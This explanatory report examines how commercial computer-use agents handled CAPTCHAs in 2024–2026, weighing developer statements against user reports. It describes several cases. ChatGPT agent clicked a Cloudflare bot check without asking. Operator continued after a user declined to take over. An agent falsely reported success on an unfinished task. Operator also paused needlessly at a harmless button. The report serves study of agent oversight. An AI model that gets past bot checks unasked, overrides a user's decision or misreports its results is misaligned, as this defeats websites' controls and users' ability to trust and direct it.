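# How commercial computer-use agents behave at CAPTCHAs, 2024–2026

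## CAPTCHAs, computer-use agents and how their meetings can end

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell human visitors from automated ones. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". According to Cloudflare's *How CAPTCHAs work*, CAPTCHAs usually appear on login and sign-up forms, online polls and checkout pages. Website operators use them to keep out programs that copy content, open accounts in bulk or post fake reviews.

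A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or desktop by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. CAPTCHAs are designed to detect automated visitors like this, but the agent works for a person who may be entitled to use the site. Companies have offered such agents to the public since late 2024. When an agent meets a CAPTCHA, it can pass or fail, but other outcomes are also possible.

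### Three kinds of test

Early CAPTCHAs required visitors to type distorted letters. This stopped being a good test about a decade ago. Shet (2014) reported in *Are you a robot?* that software could read even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Three other kinds of CAPTCHA are relevant to this report.

An image challenge asks the visitor to pick out or arrange pictures. The familiar version shows a grid of 9 or 16 squares and asks the visitor to select those that contain, say, street signs. Others ask the visitor to slide a puzzle piece into a gap or turn an object the right way up. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) inspected 200 of the most popular websites and found Google's reCAPTCHA, which may show such a grid, on 68 and sliders on 14. Picture puzzles have since lost much of their value as a filter. Roy (2026),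 a Google engineer, writes in *How Google Cloud Fraud Defense Leverages AI/ML to Protect The Internet* that computer vision now lets adversaries identify traffic lights easily.

A checkbox challenge requires one click on a box such as "Verify you are human" while background checks run. Google introduced its version in 2014, and Shet's announcement describes a risk analysis of the visitor's behaviour before, during and after the click. A picture puzzle follows only if that analysis leaves doubt. The analysis may include the cursor's path, browser cookies and the device's history.

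Cloudflare, which screens traffic for millions of websites, has its own checkbox, Turnstile, which never leads to a picture puzzle. Cloudflare employees Wolters, Guerreiro and Martinetti write in *Cloudflare is free of CAPTCHAs; Turnstile is free for everyone* that bots "definitely can check a box" and can even imitate the erratic path of a human mouse. Turnstile relies instead on data it collects in the meantime. It makes the browser perform small computations and checks its features for signs that it is not an ordinary browser.

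So the click is only the visible part of a check on browser, network and behaviour. Mozilla's *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection* reports that, among Firefox users with standard privacy settings, 59.5% of completed reCAPTCHA checkbox challenges passed on the click, without a puzzle. This rate is for Firefox users in general and doesn't measure how often an agent would pass. Another supplier, Datadome, presents its slider puzzle only to visitors whose browser or network it already distrusts, and may block them even after they solve it. Mozilla reports that up to 66.5% of solved Datadome puzzles still end in a block.

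Invisible scoring shows the visitor no puzzle or checkbox. The website rates the visitor from browser, network and behaviour signals. Google's *Choosing the type of reCAPTCHA* describes one version that returns a score without any action by the user. The site's owner can then require a second login step, hold a post for moderation or slow the visitor down. On Google's paid service, the score runs from 0.0, probably a bot, to 1.0, probably legitimate. Roy describes a collection of models behind it. Some rate the reputation of the connecting address or account, others rate how the visitor interacts with the page, and others rate the device. Site owners choose their own cut-off, so a session with the same score could pass on one site and fail on another.

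In practice the kinds overlap. Cloudflare's *Turnstile widgets* explains that Turnstile's recommended setting runs the background checks first and shows a box only to visitors who look risky. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a challenge that Google has begun to offer with AI agents in mind, a QR code meant to bring a human into the session.

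### How an agent works through a web page

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's documentation for developers, describes the basic cycle. The developer gives Claude a task and a set of permitted actions: take a screenshot, click at a given point, type, scroll. Claude then requests an action, such as a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down. The developer's software performs the action on a real or virtual machine and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until Claude answers without requesting an action or the software reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

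At a CAPTCHA, the model works from screenshots, which do not show the score that a website computes in the background. If a click fails, the model may see only that the box is still there. It can also miss a verification panel that appears and vanishes between two screenshots. When Anthropic launched the feature, it compared the view to a "flipbook" and warned that the model could miss short-lived events.

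Anthropic's documentation also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result. An agent's claim that it got past a CAPTCHA is therefore weaker evidence than the screenshot that follows. Newer versions of the tool let the model send several actions in one turn, so human approval once per turn could come too late. Anthropic advises developers who want approval for consequential steps to ask for it before each action.

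Agents also differ in whose browser they use. Some use a remote browser, which runs on a company's machines while the user watches remotely. Others work in the user's own browser, clicking in tabs where the user has already signed in. OpenAI now offers both, plus a browser inside its desktop app, according to SMARTmania's *ChatGPT nyní umí nahlížet do záložek v prohlížeči*, a Czech news report from October 2026.

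This difference matters for CAPTCHAs that check cookies and device history. A person's everyday browser usually has plenty of both, while a newly started remote browser has almost none, and its network address may belong to a data centre. The same model, behaving the same way, could therefore get different results in the two browsers. Human help is also limited, because when a user takes over a remote browser to click the box, the website still examines that browser and its connection.

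### The products, 2024 to 2026

The evidence in the following sections comes from a fairly small set of products:

- October 2024: Anthropic releases computer use for Claude as a public beta for developers. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* gave its score on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, as 14.9%, against 70–75% for people.
- January 2025: OpenAI releases Operator, an agent with a remote browser, to subscribers of its Pro plan in the United States.
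- May 2025: OpenAI moves Operator to a version of its o3 reasoning model.
- July 2025: OpenAI folds Operator into ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer.
- October 2025: Google releases Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model for developers. OpenAI launches Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in.
- July 2026: OpenAI releases ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, on a date that Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, gives as 9 July.
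- September 2026: OpenAI announces Dots, always-on agents that each run on a virtual machine in the cloud, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*.
- October 2026: OpenAI extends its Chrome add-on so that ChatGPT Work can control the user's own tabs, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports.
- November 2026: OpenAI introduces computer-use agents for healthcare software.

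These products are replaced or withdrawn quickly. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* states that the product is no longer available, and Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026. Much of what users and researchers recorded in 2025 therefore concerns products that nobody can run again. Anthropic's tool has lasted longer, though its current version dates from August 2026 and runs with much newer models. Dots were still changing late in the year. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI розширила доступ до Dots*, a Ukrainian news report, reports that they became available in Europe and on a cheaper subscription, and that they can sign in to websites through password managers.

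### What can happen at the check

An encounter between an agent and a CAPTCHA can take any of these courses:

- Hand-back: the agent stops and asks the user to take control and complete the step.
- Refusal: the agent declines to attempt the challenge, whether or not it offers a hand-back.
- Stopping with a report: the agent ends the task and tells the user that a check blocked the way.
- Getting stuck: the agent keeps trying or waiting and neither gets through nor gives up.
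- A pass after the agent acts: it clicks the box or answers the puzzle, and the website lets the session through.
- A pass with no challenge shown: the background checks raise no alarm, and the agent never meets a visible test.
- Another route: the agent leaves the page and pursues the task elsewhere, for instance on a different website.

Some of these outcomes overlap. An agent that declines to attempt an image challenge and offers the user control has made both a refusal and a hand-back. A session can also include several outcomes in sequence, as when an agent fails with two clicks, waits a long time and then asks for help.

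An agent can get stuck at a challenge without stubbornly retrying it. Cloudflare's *Interstitial Challenge Pages* explains that a visitor who fails one of its non-interactive full-page checks is shown another. A loop can also occur when the answer reaches Cloudflare from a different network address than the one that received the challenge. To someone watching the screen, both cases look as if the agent can't complete a simple click.

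The most under-reported outcome is probably that an agent passes without being shown a challenge. According to Cloudflare's *Challenges*, most visitors pass the company's checks without any interaction. Users post screenshots of agents clicking "I am not a robot" or giving up at an image grid, but they rarely report that no CAPTCHA appeared, so user reports cannot establish how often agents get through.

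Some products could get around a CAPTCHA by taking another route. ChatGPT agent had a text-only browser, a command line and direct connections to other services as well as its visual browser, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). If an agent switches from a page with a CAPTCHA to one without, it may finish the task without the user ever learning about the CAPTCHA.

### Who produces the outcome

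The model is one of four parties that can each cause one of these outcomes, and it is easy to mistake what the other three do for the model's behavior.

A model's training shapes which action it chooses next. OpenAI says in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that it trained Operator to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs.

The agent product, meaning the software around the model, determines which actions are available, which need the user's approval and whether the user can take control. In July 2026, a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)* complained that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but didn't let the user take over at the login. This is one person's account of a new release, but if it is accurate, even a model that reliably hands control back to the user could not have done so there.

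The browser provider is the company that runs the remote browser an agent controls. It may be the agent's developer or an outside supplier, and an outside supplier may handle CAPTCHAs itself, without the model deciding to.

The website chooses the kind of check, how strict it is and what happens after a bad score. According to Zhen, Google's newer platform also lets site owners allow or block agents by risk score, type of automation and identity. This matters for signed agents, whose web requests carry a cryptographic signature that marks them as automated.

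Even when an outcome does come from the model, it can be evidence of either capability, which is what an agent can do when instructed, or propensity, which is what it does unprompted in ordinary use. If Operator hands every image challenge back to the user, as OpenAI trained it to, that shows its propensity but not whether it could have solved the challenges. A researcher who instructs a model to solve a hundred image grids learns about its capability but very little about what it would do if it met one while ordering groceries.

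Any agent that can operate a web page can click a CAPTCHA checkbox, so the click demonstrates no special skill, and whether the agent passes depends largely on the score the CAPTCHA service gives the browser. Whether the agent asks before clicking is more informative. ChatGPT agent clicked without asking in a much-publicised case in July 2025.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table and later publishes two screenshots from the session. The first shows a verification panel still loading, and the second shows the booking form. These screenshots are consistent with several explanations. The model may have clicked a box in the panel and passed the website's checks. The user may have taken control through a feature of the product and clicked the box. The browser provider's software may have dealt with the check before the model received its next screenshot. Or the website may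 never have asked for a click, because its background checks finished and the panel closed by itself.

The screenshots reveal something about the model's propensity only in the first case, and they do not establish in any of the cases that it can solve a puzzle. A full log of the agent's actions would show whether the model issued a click, but determining whether that click got the session through would require the records of the browser provider and the website.

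## Handing control back and refusing: what developers said and what users saw

Few users publish full logs of an agent's session, so much of what the public knows about agents at CAPTCHAs comes from developers' descriptions of what they trained an agent to do and users' accounts of what they saw it do. Developers know about the training but have an interest in showing the product at its best. Users have watched a real session, but often only one, and they usually can't tell why it went the way it did.

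### What OpenAI said

In its January 2025 launch post for Operator, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the agent to ask the user to take over for logins, for payment details and "when solving CAPTCHAs". Users could also take control at any time, and OpenAI said that Operator would hand control back when it got stuck. Operator might therefore hand back control at a CAPTCHA because it recognised the challenge and left it alone, as trained, or because it tried the challenge and failed, and a user who had not been watching would see the same request in both cases.

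OpenAI made this statement in its instructions for using the product. The same post also lists takeover as a safeguard for sensitive information such as passwords and card details, without mentioning CAPTCHAs. That safeguard protects privacy, since Operator does not collect or take screenshots of what the user types while in control. A CAPTCHA answer isn't secret, so privacy doesn't explain why Operator should leave it to the user, and OpenAI gave no other reason. It may have wanted to respect websites' wish for a human visitor, or it may have expected the agent to fail at the puzzles. The second reason would weaken as the models improved.

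OpenAI was describing how it trained Operator, and training makes a behavior likely but doesn't guarantee it. The Operator system card reports no test of how reliably the agent asked users to take over, and one published video shows Operator continuing by itself after the user declined.

When OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it no longer mentioned CAPTCHAs in the launch post. It still said there that users would take over for logins and that the agent would ask permission before purchases and refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. OpenAI also changed its advice about getting stuck. The agent might still ask for details it needed, but if a task "feels stuck", users could pause it, ask for a progress summary or stop it, which relies on them to notice the problem.

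OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent, as of September 2026, doesn't mention CAPTCHAs either. According to the page, the agent pauses at a login and prompts the user to take over the browser, and it may be unable to visit certain websites for reasons of security, safety or compliance. Someone who sees only the final message could mistake a task that ended at one of those sites for a refusal at a CAPTCHA.

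None of this shows that OpenAI stopped training its agent to ask. OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that it had strengthened the controls from Operator, and a launch post can leave out details. But ChatGPT agent clicked a verification box without asking that same month, so anyone relying on the Operator statement would have been wrong about at least one kind of challenge. The statement may never have covered that case, since "solving" fits an image puzzle better than a single click and OpenAI had not said whether it meant both.

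A year later, OpenAI's documentation described a different response to CAPTCHAs for the remote browser in ChatGPT Work, the successor to ChatGPT agent. A July 2026 version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says "the task may stop" if a website presents a CAPTCHA, requires sign-in or blocks automated access. ChatGPT can then return the page or source so that the user can review what happened. OpenAI doesn't say whether the task sometimes continues, or how it would. Operator, by contrast, had been trained to hand the browser over to the user.

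At launch, this browser worked only on public pages. It could not accept passwords, use a password manager or complete payments. These limits probably explain why the forum user who complained in July could not take over at LinkedIn's login.

OpenAI changed this in August 2026. According to Notebookcheck, the agent now stops at a login page and shows a form where the user types the username, the password and, if the site requires one, a two-factor code. Before the form appears, a separate model checks where the data would go and whether the page looks like phishing. The form lets users sign in without operating the remote browser themselves. It helps less with image challenges, which users have to complete on the page itself.

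### What Anthropic said

Anthropic offers Claude both to developers, who build it into their own software, and to users in finished products. Its statements about CAPTCHAs are much clearer for the finished products.

Anthropic doesn't mention CAPTCHAs in the September 2025 version of its computer-use documentation for developers. It advises developers to have a human confirm decisions with real consequences and any step that requires affirmative consent, such as accepting cookies or agreeing to terms of service. A developer could reasonably read this advice as covering a box marked "I'm not a robot".

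In the same documentation, however, Anthropic says it restricts Claude's ability to create accounts, generate and share content "or otherwise engage in human impersonation" on social media and similar platforms. Anthropic kept this restriction in the October 2026 version, which also does not mention CAPTCHAs, but removed a remark that it might update the capability later.

When Anthropic released the tool, it announced that it had systems for "nudging" Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*). Anthropic introduced these measures with the coming US elections in mind.

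These limits are the closest thing in the developer documentation to a rule about CAPTCHAs, but they concern social media and account creation, so they don't cover a CAPTCHA on a shop's checkout page. On a social network's sign-up form, Claude may stop because the task is to create an account, whether or not the form has a CAPTCHA. A user can't tell why it stopped unless Claude explains, and the explanation may be incomplete.

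Anthropic's later guidance for developers, the May 2026 post *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, does not cover CAPTCHAs, account creation or impersonation. It recommends that an agent ask the user for confirmation before irreversible actions such as submitting forms, making purchases or sending messages. The main reason is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to divert the agent from its task. As a side effect, a developer who followed this advice might have a person present when a form included a CAPTCHA.

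The post does discuss checkboxes as targets that are hard to hit. A box 16 pixels wide on a very high-resolution screen shrinks to about 5 pixels when the developer's software reduces the screenshot to the size Anthropic recommends for most models, and Claude can then miss it. An agent that seems stuck at a verification box may therefore be clicking beside it, without the website having rejected anything. The instructions Anthropic supplied with the tool in 2024, which Willison reproduces, told Claude to adjust the cursor's position if a click on a program or link had no effect. This is sensible advice for an ordinary button, but at a checkbox challenge that keeps returning, it could produce repeated clicks that look like determination to get through.

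Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the 2026 documentation for a tool that also gives Claude the structure of a web page, doesn't mention CAPTCHAs either. With both tools, the developer supplies the browser and so decides whether a user can take control of it. Anthropic acknowledges that some applications run without a human in the loop. In those, Claude can stop and report, but it has nobody to hand control to.

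Claude Code, one of Anthropic's finished products, is a programming agent that can work in the user's own Chrome browser through an extension called Claude in Chrome. In a November 2026 version of the documentation for this feature, Anthropic says that Claude stops at login pages and CAPTCHAs and asks the user to complete them by hand. The Operator statement describes the same behaviour just as clearly.

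Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page from the same month, lists "bypassing captchas" among the things Claude may not do, along with stock trading and scraping facial images. A prohibition suggests a refusal and a pause suggests a hand-back, but Claude can do both by declining the challenge and asking the user to complete it. It is unclear whether "bypassing" covers any attempt at a challenge, including one click on a box, or only tricks that avoid the challenge altogether.

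Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* uses different wording again, saying in a passage about the extension's older side panel that Claude cannot create accounts or bypass "bot authorizations". It then refers the reader to a list of actions that Anthropic prohibits whatever permissions the user has given. That list includes creating accounts, but not bot authorizations or CAPTCHAs. One of the help pages also prohibits Claude from entering sensitive data, while the other allows it with the user's explicit permission. These pages are good evidence that Anthropic wants Claude to leave CAPTCHAs to people, but their wording is too inconsistent to be good evidence of the exact rule Claude follows.

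The guide also describes a "Skip all approvals" mode, in which Claude does not pause to ask and nothing automatically checks its actions. In that mode, any restraint at a CAPTCHA would presumably have to come from the model itself. Anthropic doesn't say whether the pause it describes for Claude Code still happens when approvals are skipped.

Claude's desktop app has a built-in browser with the same safeguards as Claude in Chrome, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. Anthropic lists three: Claude asks before acting on a site for the first time, it cannot open high-risk sites, and automatic checks compare its actions with the user's request. The document doesn't mention CAPTCHAs, so users have to infer that Claude in Chrome's CAPTCHA prohibition also applies.

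### What users saw

A test from Operator's launch day is consistent with OpenAI's statement. In *ChatGPT launches Operator web browser agent*, a post for the company Scrunch, MacCloy reported that services such as Cloudflare and Akamai flagged some of Operator's requests as bot activity, which usually led to a CAPTCHA. Operator did not solve it, and the user had to take over. MacCloy called this a conservative choice that should please website administrators but adds "a lot of friction in some cases".

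That remark suggests he ran into the problem himself, but he doesn't say how many CAPTCHAs he saw or what kind. OpenAI had also announced the same behaviour that day, so his description may partly repeat the announcement. His post is reasonable evidence that the first version of Operator handed at least some CAPTCHAs back to the user, but it doesn't show how often Operator failed to do so.

MacCloy also saw Operator ask for confirmation it didn't need. While looking for a product for his car, it stopped at a large red "Continue" button in a search form, although pressing the button would only have advanced the search. He suspected that the button's design had caused the pause.

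Another early user had the opposite complaint. Futurism quotes a member of a Reddit forum for ChatGPT Pro subscribers who found Operator too slow and was annoyed that it "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". This is one person's experience with the early 2025 preview. In the quoted complaint, the user doesn't say how often this happened or mention CAPTCHAs, so it can't show that Operator failed to hand back control at one. Together with MacCloy's red button, it does suggest that Operator was poor at detecting when it needed a person. A CAPTCHA should be easier to detect because it usually carries a label such as "Verify you are human", but this is a guess that neither user tested.

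Willison's account of trying computer use with Claude doesn't show whether it asked for help, refused or clicked through when it met a CAPTCHA. He tried the feature on its release day in October 2024, using the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released with it. He had Claude search his own website, write and run small programs, install software, query his blog's database and attempt a Sudoku, which it failed to solve. He mentions no CAPTCHA, and few of these tasks would have led to one.

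In a more recent test, handing control back to the user worked. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a reviewer's trial of ChatGPT Work in August 2026, the day after OpenAI added sign-in. On an iPhone, he asked the agent to fetch data from Apple's website for affiliate link reports. He had to take over the browser to solve a CAPTCHA, which he managed "after several challenges", and the agent then collected and analysed the data. He stayed signed in and could use the same session from his Mac.

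This is one success on one site, and it happened at a login, as did most of the hand-backs that users describe in any detail. These cases are limited evidence of how agents handle CAPTCHAs, because OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their agents stop for logins anyway. When a login page also has a CAPTCHA, the agent would ask for the user even if its developer had never trained it to leave CAPTCHAs alone. A page that shows a CAPTCHA but needs no password or payment, such as a public search page, would give clearer evidence. MacCloy may have seen such pages, since he describes CAPTCHAs set off by Operator's traffic in general, but he doesn't name them.

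### Why a hand-back can fail

An agent that asks the user for help may still be unable to continue its task. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT Agent not passing Cloudflare verification for chatgpt.com*, a user describes trying to give ChatGPT agent access to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, through the ChatGPT website. When the agent's browser showed Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" box, the user took control and ticked it. Cloudflare processed the check and then showed the box again, and ticking it a second time did not help.

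The most likely explanation is that Cloudflare was still judging the same remote browser and connection, regardless of who clicked. MacCloy had found that Operator's requests came from Microsoft Azure addresses, and he said that some of the requests raised an alarm because they came from a cloud. If Cloudflare distrusted ChatGPT agent's browser for a similar reason, a human click would not have removed the cause.

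Nobody in the thread confirmed that this is what happened. Cloudflare's checks can also loop when the answer comes from a different IP address than the one that received the challenge, which could happen if a remote browser's traffic switched between addresses. The user would see the same loop in either case.

Other posters in the thread report trouble at Cloudflare checks on Shopify, Apollo.io and Zotero, and several more say only that they have the same problem. Their posts support the complaint but add little detail. Only the opening post makes clear that a person did the clicking, and it describes two attempts. One poster writes that "Operator is not able to solve it", which may mean that the agent tried the CAPTCHA itself. The Zotero user had got past the login with the agent about two months earlier but no longer could. Something had changed at OpenAI, Cloudflare or Zotero since then,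 so a hand-back that works once may not work on the next visit.

The site in the opening post was OpenAI's own. On its later help page, OpenAI refers website owners who want to admit ChatGPT agent to a guide on allowlisting, which means setting the site's defences to let the agent through. Allowlisting addresses the cause more directly than having the user take over, but users usually can't arrange it.

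The reviewer's success on Apple's site shows that handing control back to the user can work with a remote browser, but he also had failures. ChatGPT Work did not function at all in Safari on his Mac. On some websites, security measures kept him from logging in. On others, the agent correctly asked him to take over, but he couldn't because the interface had frozen or the login panel did not appear. MacStories does not say how many failures there were or which of the sites had CAPTCHAs.

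A hand-back can also fail after the user has finished. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT agent tries to continue from where it stopped, but may have to re-establish the run or prompt the user again. If it has to reload the page, the website may well present a new CAPTCHA.

Claude in Chrome avoids the remote-browser problem because the user completes the CAPTCHA in their everyday browser. The website may still flag how the agent behaved before the pause.

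Successful hand-backs are poorly recorded. ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. This protected passwords, but it also meant that if the user completed a CAPTCHA, the next screenshot would show only the page behind it. Companies that used the agent could not find the missing step in OpenAI's compliance logs, which recorded the conversation but not the agent's individual actions.

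## Reported cases of agents passing a CAPTCHA

Users and journalists have published only a few accounts of an agent seeming to pass a CAPTCHA by itself. A video from early 2025, featured in BGR's *Watch ChatGPT's Operator AI Agent Solve A CAPTCHA Like A Human* (2025), shows Operator asking the user to take over and then completing the challenge after the user declined. A single Reddit post about Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, received most of the publicity. The next case to attract attention, which involved Google's Gemini, turned out to be a mistake.

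### The screenshots of July 2025

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. Later that month, the Reddit user logkn posted two screenshots to r/OpenAI with the title "Agent casually clicking the 'I am not a robot' button". Both showed the ChatGPT window, where the agent comments on its work so that the user can check it.

In the first screenshot, the agent has put a link into a web form and reached Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" box. It writes that it will click the box and adds, "This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot". No image challenge appeared, and in the second screenshot the agent writes that "the Cloudflare challenge was successful" and that it will now click the Convert button.

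Tom's Hardware's report *ChatGPT agent casually brushes aside ‘I am not a robot’ captcha* notes that Logkn gave no background on the task, and journalists described it differently. ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, says the agent was converting a video. Futurism mentions "some sort of link conversion site", and Tom's Hardware thought the form asked for the target language of a translation. A video converter fits the screenshots best, since such sites ask visitors to paste a link and press a button. None of the three outlets names the site, so their readers could not try the same check.

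The agent probably clicked the box itself, because its commentary with these screenshots announces the click first and reports success afterwards. It is unlikely that the user took over in between or that the panel closed before the agent acted. The agent doesn't ask for permission in any of the commentary that the press quoted. OpenAI had promised at launch that it would ask "before taking actions of consequence", so the agent presumably didn't treat clicking the box as one.

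The screenshots show little about the agent's skill, since its only visible task was one click. It is more surprising that Cloudflare accepted the browser. If the site used Turnstile's recommended setting, the box appeared because Cloudflare had some doubt about the agent's browser, yet it let the browser through after the click. Willison found in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent* (2025) that the agent signed its web requests, so Cloudflare may even have recognised it. Only Cloudflare's records could show why the session passed.

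The claim of success also comes from the agent itself. ITC.ua writes that the agent then started the conversion, but in its commentary the agent says only that it is about to click Convert. A finished video file would have been better evidence that the website had accepted the session.

### How one post became a general claim

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news about harm and possible harm from AI. Its entry on this case, *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns*, lists 26 articles from 28 July to 1 August 2025, the earliest by Ars Technica. Futurism, ITC.ua and PC Gamer's *'This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot'* all name Ars Technica as their source. Tom's Hardware credits the German site WinFuture but describes the same two screenshots.

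The OECD monitor lists coverage of the story from outlets in India, Mexico, Spain, Argentina and the United States, some of which appear twice, but none of its summaries mentions a second recorded pass. The coverage therefore adds almost nothing to logkn's evidence that the event took place.

Some outlets also presented the one case as a general ability. The Independent's *ChatGPT can now pass the ‘I’m not a robot’ test* says early users had found the agent able "to easily bypass security checkpoints", but the only incident it describes is logkn's. *ChatGPT has officially passed the ‘I Am Not a Robot’ captcha test*, from the gaming site Dexerto, likewise attributes the discovery to "some early adopters" and quotes the same commentary. It also says the agent takes control of users' PCs, but the agent worked on its own virtual computer.

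Dexerto also reports, without giving a source, that the agent had instructions not to complete CAPTCHAs and that it asks for human help when a challenge involves picking out images or identifying characters. Both claims resemble what OpenAI had said about Operator in January, and the writer may have assumed that the same rules still applied. OpenAI did not repeat them in its launch post for ChatGPT agent.

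PC Gamer was more careful, writing that the agent had "reportedly" clicked the button, and it looked at the replies to logkn's post. One person had tried to have the agent create a server on Discord, a chat platform, and said Discord promptly banned them. Another said the agent had refused to do a CAPTCHA. These replies are as anecdotal as the original post, and weaker as evidence because they have no screenshots. They still matter because they appeared under the same post that other outlets used to announce that ChatGPT could now pass the test.

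The ban also shows that a website can let an agent through a check and still act against the account later. A screenshot taken just after the click would look like a success whether or not the site later acted. PC Gamer's short description does not make clear what prompted Discord's ban. The account may have broken another rule, or Discord may have reacted to the speed or pattern of the agent's actions.

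### Attempts to repeat it

On 29 July, one day after the Ars Technica article, the Canadian news site SaskToday.ca ran a column by the technology commentator Shelly Palmer headlined "Is ChatGPT Agent really fooling CAPTCHAs?" According to the OECD summary, Palmer found no verified evidence that the agent had done so, and attempts to reproduce the behaviour failed.

The summary doesn't give the number of attempts, the websites or, most importantly, how the attempts failed. If the agent stopped and asked Palmer to take over, it behaved differently than it had for logkn. If it clicked the box and Cloudflare blocked it, it behaved the same way and only the website's response differed. Either would be evidence against a general claim that ChatGPT agent gets past Cloudflare, but only the first would be evidence against the claim that it clicks without asking.

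A few failures also don't rule out a fairly high success rate. An agent that passes half of all checks would fail three independent attempts in a row one time in eight. Repeated attempts on the same site in one afternoon are not independent, because Cloudflare may classify the browser and its connection the same way each time.

A reviewer for Android Authority saw the opposite behaviour when he tested the same product. He asked ChatGPT agent to shop at Walmart for everything he needed to make a pizza. Almost immediately, Walmart's site showed a verification screen that required a human to press and hold a button. The agent recognised the screen and asked him to take over briefly and complete the step, which surprised him.

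This challenge had no pictures to interpret either, so the two sessions don't fit a simple rule that the agent does easy checks itself and leaves puzzles to people. The agent may have treated Cloudflare's box as one more field in a form it had nearly finished, and Walmart's screen as a barrier to the whole site. It may also have asked for help because it had no way to hold a button down. Two sessions are too few to choose between these explanations, and an agent may behave differently on two visits to the same page.

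The OECD monitor classed the logkn case as an "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and not as an "AI incident", an event in which an AI system has led to harm. Its reasoning was that the ability to get past bot checks might later help someone gain unauthorised access or commit fraud, but that nobody had reported any harm. It also noted the lack of independent verification.

Both the summary and the classification are AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's contents as its official view. The labels are not very consistent. The monitor lists two articles from the Indian site ETCISO with the same headline, but labels the 30 July version a hazard and the 31 July version an incident. It also labels a WebProNews article an incident, partly on the grounds that the pass itself breached security controls. Palmer's column, whose main point was that the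 event might not have happened, counts as a hazard. The classification is therefore a judgment about possible consequences and does not confirm that ChatGPT agent passed Cloudflare's check.

### The Gemini correction

On 7 October 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The model had no consumer product, but anyone could try it in a demo run by Browserbase, which supplies remote browsers for AI agents. Willison (2025), a blogger, tried the demo and was "delighted and slightly horrified" when it seemed to start by opening Google's website and solving its CAPTCHA to run a search.

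Willison published a post, with a screenshot, reporting that Gemini had solved a CAPTCHA. He then learned that Browserbase has CAPTCHA solving built into its service. A longer video of the session showed that Browserbase had solved the challenge while Gemini was still reasoning about it. Willison deleted several social media posts repeating the claim and published a retraction saying he deeply regretted the error.

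He was right that a CAPTCHA appeared, that it was completed, and that the search then went ahead, but he wrongly credited Gemini with completing it. The mistake was natural, because Gemini was processing the challenge when the solution appeared on the screen. A single screenshot could not have revealed the error, but the longer video showed that the challenge was already complete before Gemini acted on it.

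Willison's corrected account is still weak evidence about Gemini's propensity to attempt CAPTCHAs. In the retraction, he describes the model as thinking about solving the CAPTCHA, and in a comment on the forum Hacker News he said that it had tried to. In either version, the model was inclined to deal with the challenge although the user had only asked for a search. The episode doesn't show whether Gemini would have succeeded.

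A VentureBeat reporter had a similar experience in the same demo. He asked for highly rated solar lights on Amazon and watched what he took to be Gemini completing a Google CAPTCHA within seconds. The CAPTCHA required selecting all the boxes with a motorcycle. Nobody has confirmed what solved it, but Browserbase is more likely than Gemini, because the demo and the CAPTCHA provider were the same as in the earlier case.

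Google had designed Gemini to propose a click on a CAPTCHA's checkbox but flag the click as needing the user's confirmation. The VentureBeat article doesn't mention any request for confirmation. This also suggests that the browser provider dealt with the challenge before Gemini proposed anything, although the reporter may have left the request out of a brief account.

The agent stalled after the CAPTCHA and then displayed a message that the task was complete, but the solar lights never appeared in a list of results, let alone in the basket. Because an agent can wrongly report its own success, the line "the Cloudflare challenge was successful" in logkn's second screenshot warrants some caution.

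Google's documentation recommended the Browserbase demo as one of the two easiest ways to test the model, so many people probably first saw Gemini encounter a CAPTCHA in a browser with its own solver. More reports from the demo would not have helped much in showing whether Gemini itself could pass one. Even if ten users had each seen a motorcycle grid disappear, they could all have been watching Browserbase's software.

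The Hacker News discussion shows how such a claim persists. In a thread started by the user xnx, another user wrote that Gemini had got through Google's own reCAPTCHA demonstration page. Willison's correction appears directly below. Under the correction, a third user found it interesting that Google allows Gemini to solve CAPTCHAs, when OpenAI's agent makes the user do it "despite being fully able to solve them". Willison had edited his comment, so this user may have been replying to an earlier version. The mistaken premise is still visible below the correction, as is the claim about OpenAI's agent, for which the user offers no evidence.

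In the same discussion, a user reported that Gemini quickly passed the first two levels of a browser game that imitates CAPTCHAs, a checkbox and a picture of a stop sign, and got most of the way through a third with wavy text. There was no obvious reason for Browserbase's solver to run, since the game wasn't protecting anything. If the report is accurate, it is better evidence of Gemini's visual skill than the Google searches were. It still doesn't count as passing a real CAPTCHA, because a game doesn't need to check the browser, the connection or the visitor's history.

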